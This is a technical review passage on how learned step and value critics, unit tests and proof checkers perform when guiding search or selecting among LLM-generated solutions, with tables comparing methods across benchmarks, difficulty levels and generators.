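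Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, even if the user can't tell which one. A user who needs a single answer and can't check it would care more about the results with one solution, where search was better.

To find out where searches went wrong, the researchers completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failed searches guided by the value critic, the generator had produced valid partial solutions but the critic had discarded them all. These figures probably overstate the critic's mistakes, because with the 16 completions used on MATH, a partial solution that leads to the right answer only 3 percent of the time would count as valid 39 percent of the time.

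*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several tree searches with best-of-N selection on 23 problems, using a Qwen generator and the step critic made for it. No tree search beat best-of-N, although the searches used more computation. The critic's scores became less reliable further into a solution. Best-of-N avoids many of these errors because it scores only complete solutions.

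### Hard problems and unfamiliar ones

A search can discard every valid branch even on problems similar to the critic's training data. Suppose the critic ranks a valid step above an invalid one 80 percent of the time, with normally distributed scores, and the search keeps the top eight of 64 steps. The search almost never discards every valid step if half of the steps are valid, but if only one is valid, it discards that step about half the time. Yu and colleagues found that failures were most common where valid partial solutions were rare, which this effect could explain without any extrapolation error.

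They also repeated their tests with one level of difficulty left out of training. The table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath:

| Test problems | Value critic, 1 solution | Value critic, 32 solutions | Step critic, 1 solution | Step critic, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 | 18.9 | −24.4 |
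| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

When the training data included all levels, the value critic's shortfall at 32 solutions grew by 21 points from level 1 to level 5. Leaving a level out added only 6.5 or 8.9 points to the value critic's shortfall and 2.3 or 1.3 to the step critic's. Difficulty therefore accounts for most of the pattern.

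Even the smaller effect may not come from the critic alone. The researchers also left the same problems out of the generator's training, which changed both the proposals and the repeated-sampling baseline. A cleaner test would keep the generator fixed and compare two critics trained on equal numbers of problems, with only one critic's training set including problems from the level in question.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, kept the generator and critics fixed and changed the subject. The generator was a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both critics came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen step critic, which the researchers used unchanged in one case and retrained in the other to predict success from ten continuations per partial solution. The critics' training data included problems from MATH, but the other four benchmarks were outside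 it. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Beam search, step critic | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search, value critic | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| 25 samples, votes weighted by step critic | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 |

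On unfamiliar questions outside mathematics, using the step critic to guide search at every step gave worse results than taking one sample. The same critic was useful when applied once, to finished solutions. On ScienceQA, a vote among 25 solutions weighted by its scores reached 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 63.4 percent for an unweighted vote.

Unfamiliar subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the value critic was trained on similar mathematics and search guided by it beat a single sampled answer in every case. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step critic can favour steps that are correct but make no progress. In line with this, searches on MATH generated about 19,800 tokens per problem with the step critic and 12,300 with the value critic.

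In larger searches on random sets of 100 problems, accuracy with the step critic began to fall at about three branches on ScienceQA and five on OlympiadBench, but search stayed competitive on MATH. The generator solves ScienceQA questions more often than OlympiadBench problems, so if difficulty alone caused the decline, accuracy should have fallen first on OlympiadBench. This is some evidence that unfamiliarity matters, though ScienceQA is multiple-choice, and guessing makes it look easier.

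Comparing a critic with a second one can help show whether a low score on unfamiliar data reflects the difficulty of the examples. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested critics that judge translations of ordinary language into formal logic. It measured the probability that a critic scores a correct translation above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A process reward model scored 0.756 on the kind of data it was trained on and 0.588 on an unfamiliar set, ProverQA. The paper's own critic, which also had not trained on ProverQA, scored 0.964 there, so the examples were not inherently hard to judge. On another unfamiliar set, LogicNLI, the process reward model scored 0.559 and the best critic only 0.642, so the process reward model's low score there may largely reflect difficulty. On three other unfamiliar sets, the process reward model did slightly better than on the kind of data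 it was trained on.

### Judging another generator

A critic trained on one generator's solutions can still help others. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used a step critic built on Mistral 7B to guide three generators through 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. At each step the search kept up to four branches out of 16:

| Generator | One sample | Search with four branches | Share of errors removed |
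|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | 12% |

The stronger generators gained fewer points, but they had fewer errors to correct. The two studies don't conflict, because the baseline was a single sample, which Yu and colleagues' searches usually beat too. The researchers did not try wider searches because each four-branch run on a single subject took about a week on one graphics processor.

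When Dalal and colleagues replaced the critic with the generator's own confidence in its text, four branches lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. They explain the contrast with a limit on the useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

where Δ is the difference in true quality between one correct candidate and the equally bad others, and σ is the standard deviation of the critic's noise. If Δ = 2σ the limit is 8.4, and if Δ = σ it is only 2.6.

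The formula gives roughly the point at which the best-scored wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one. Selection can still beat chance beyond that point. With Δ = σ and four candidates, the right one scores highest about 55 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random pick. As with best-of-N selection, equal normal noise can't explain a decline, so the errors must systematically favour some wrong steps.

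Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested 19 reward models on finished MATH solutions from two Llama 3.1 generators, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With one fixed score threshold for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

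The reward models had therefore mostly scored all of the larger model's answers higher, right and wrong alike. Such a shift matters if a program accepts answers above a fixed score or pools candidates from both generators, but it doesn't change the ranking of one generator's candidates for the same problem.

### Relying less on the highest score

Yu and colleagues tried choosing branches at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to be drawn, and measured how often at least one valid branch survived a selection. Their most random setting raised that rate by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the left-out levels. At that setting, a branch scored 1 is only about 11 percent more likely to be drawn than a branch scored 0, so nearly ignoring the critic's scores preserved valid branches better than ranking by them. Random choices are also more varied, which helps when only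 one of eight branches has to be valid.

The researchers also completed each partial solution once and had the same critic score the result. Using only that score improved selection by 1.7 points on MATH and by 6.0 and 2.5 points on the left-out levels, which suggests that the critic judged finished solutions more reliably than partial ones. They tested both remedies on individual selections and didn't report results for complete searches.

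Fadeeva and colleagues ran complete searches with random selection. Their method proposes one step at a time and accepts it with probability (V·Q)^α, where V is the step critic's score, Q is the value critic's score, and α sets how much the critics count. If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.5, the method accepts the step 45 percent of the time at α = 1 and about 2 percent of the time at α = 5. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions separately and takes a majority vote.

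With α = 10, the method averaged 63.1 percent over the five benchmarks. Beam search with the value critic averaged 58.7 percent, or 60.7 percent with a vote over its finished solutions, so voting accounts for part of the difference. Raising α to 20 lowered the method's average to 62.5 percent.

### Exact checkers

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct output. It doesn't extrapolate, because it follows the same rule however unusual the program is. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tested.

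Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a much larger test suite for the same problems. The original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. Since the tests were the same for every model, the difference must come from the wrong programs, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A critic that accepts more wrong answers from a new generator is therefore not necessarily extrapolating badly.

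Hard problems also make incomplete tests less reliable. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5 percent of wrong ones. If 20 percent of the generated programs are correct, then 83 percent of the accepted ones are. On a harder problem, where only 1 percent of the generated programs are correct, that share falls to 17 percent. Sampling more programs makes it more likely that one passes, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

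Exact checks fitted to one generator's outputs may also transfer poorly to another's. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) had language models write small sets of Python checks to predict whether GPT-4.1's outputs were correct, then applied the checks to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when checks accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. For the checks written by GPT-5.4, F1 fell from 79.6 to 78.7 on programming, but from 85.1 to 49.7 on tasks that require calling software functions. F1 also depends on how often the generator is right, so poor transfer may not explain the whole drop.

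A proof checker is stricter than a set of tests because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. However, it needs the problem in formal language, and it can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original question. It can confirm that the steps of an unfinished proof are valid, but it can't determine which unfinished proof is worth continuing, so a search for proofs may still use a learned critic to rank its branches. If the critic discards the only promising branch, the search finds no proof, but the checker keeps it from returning an invalid one.
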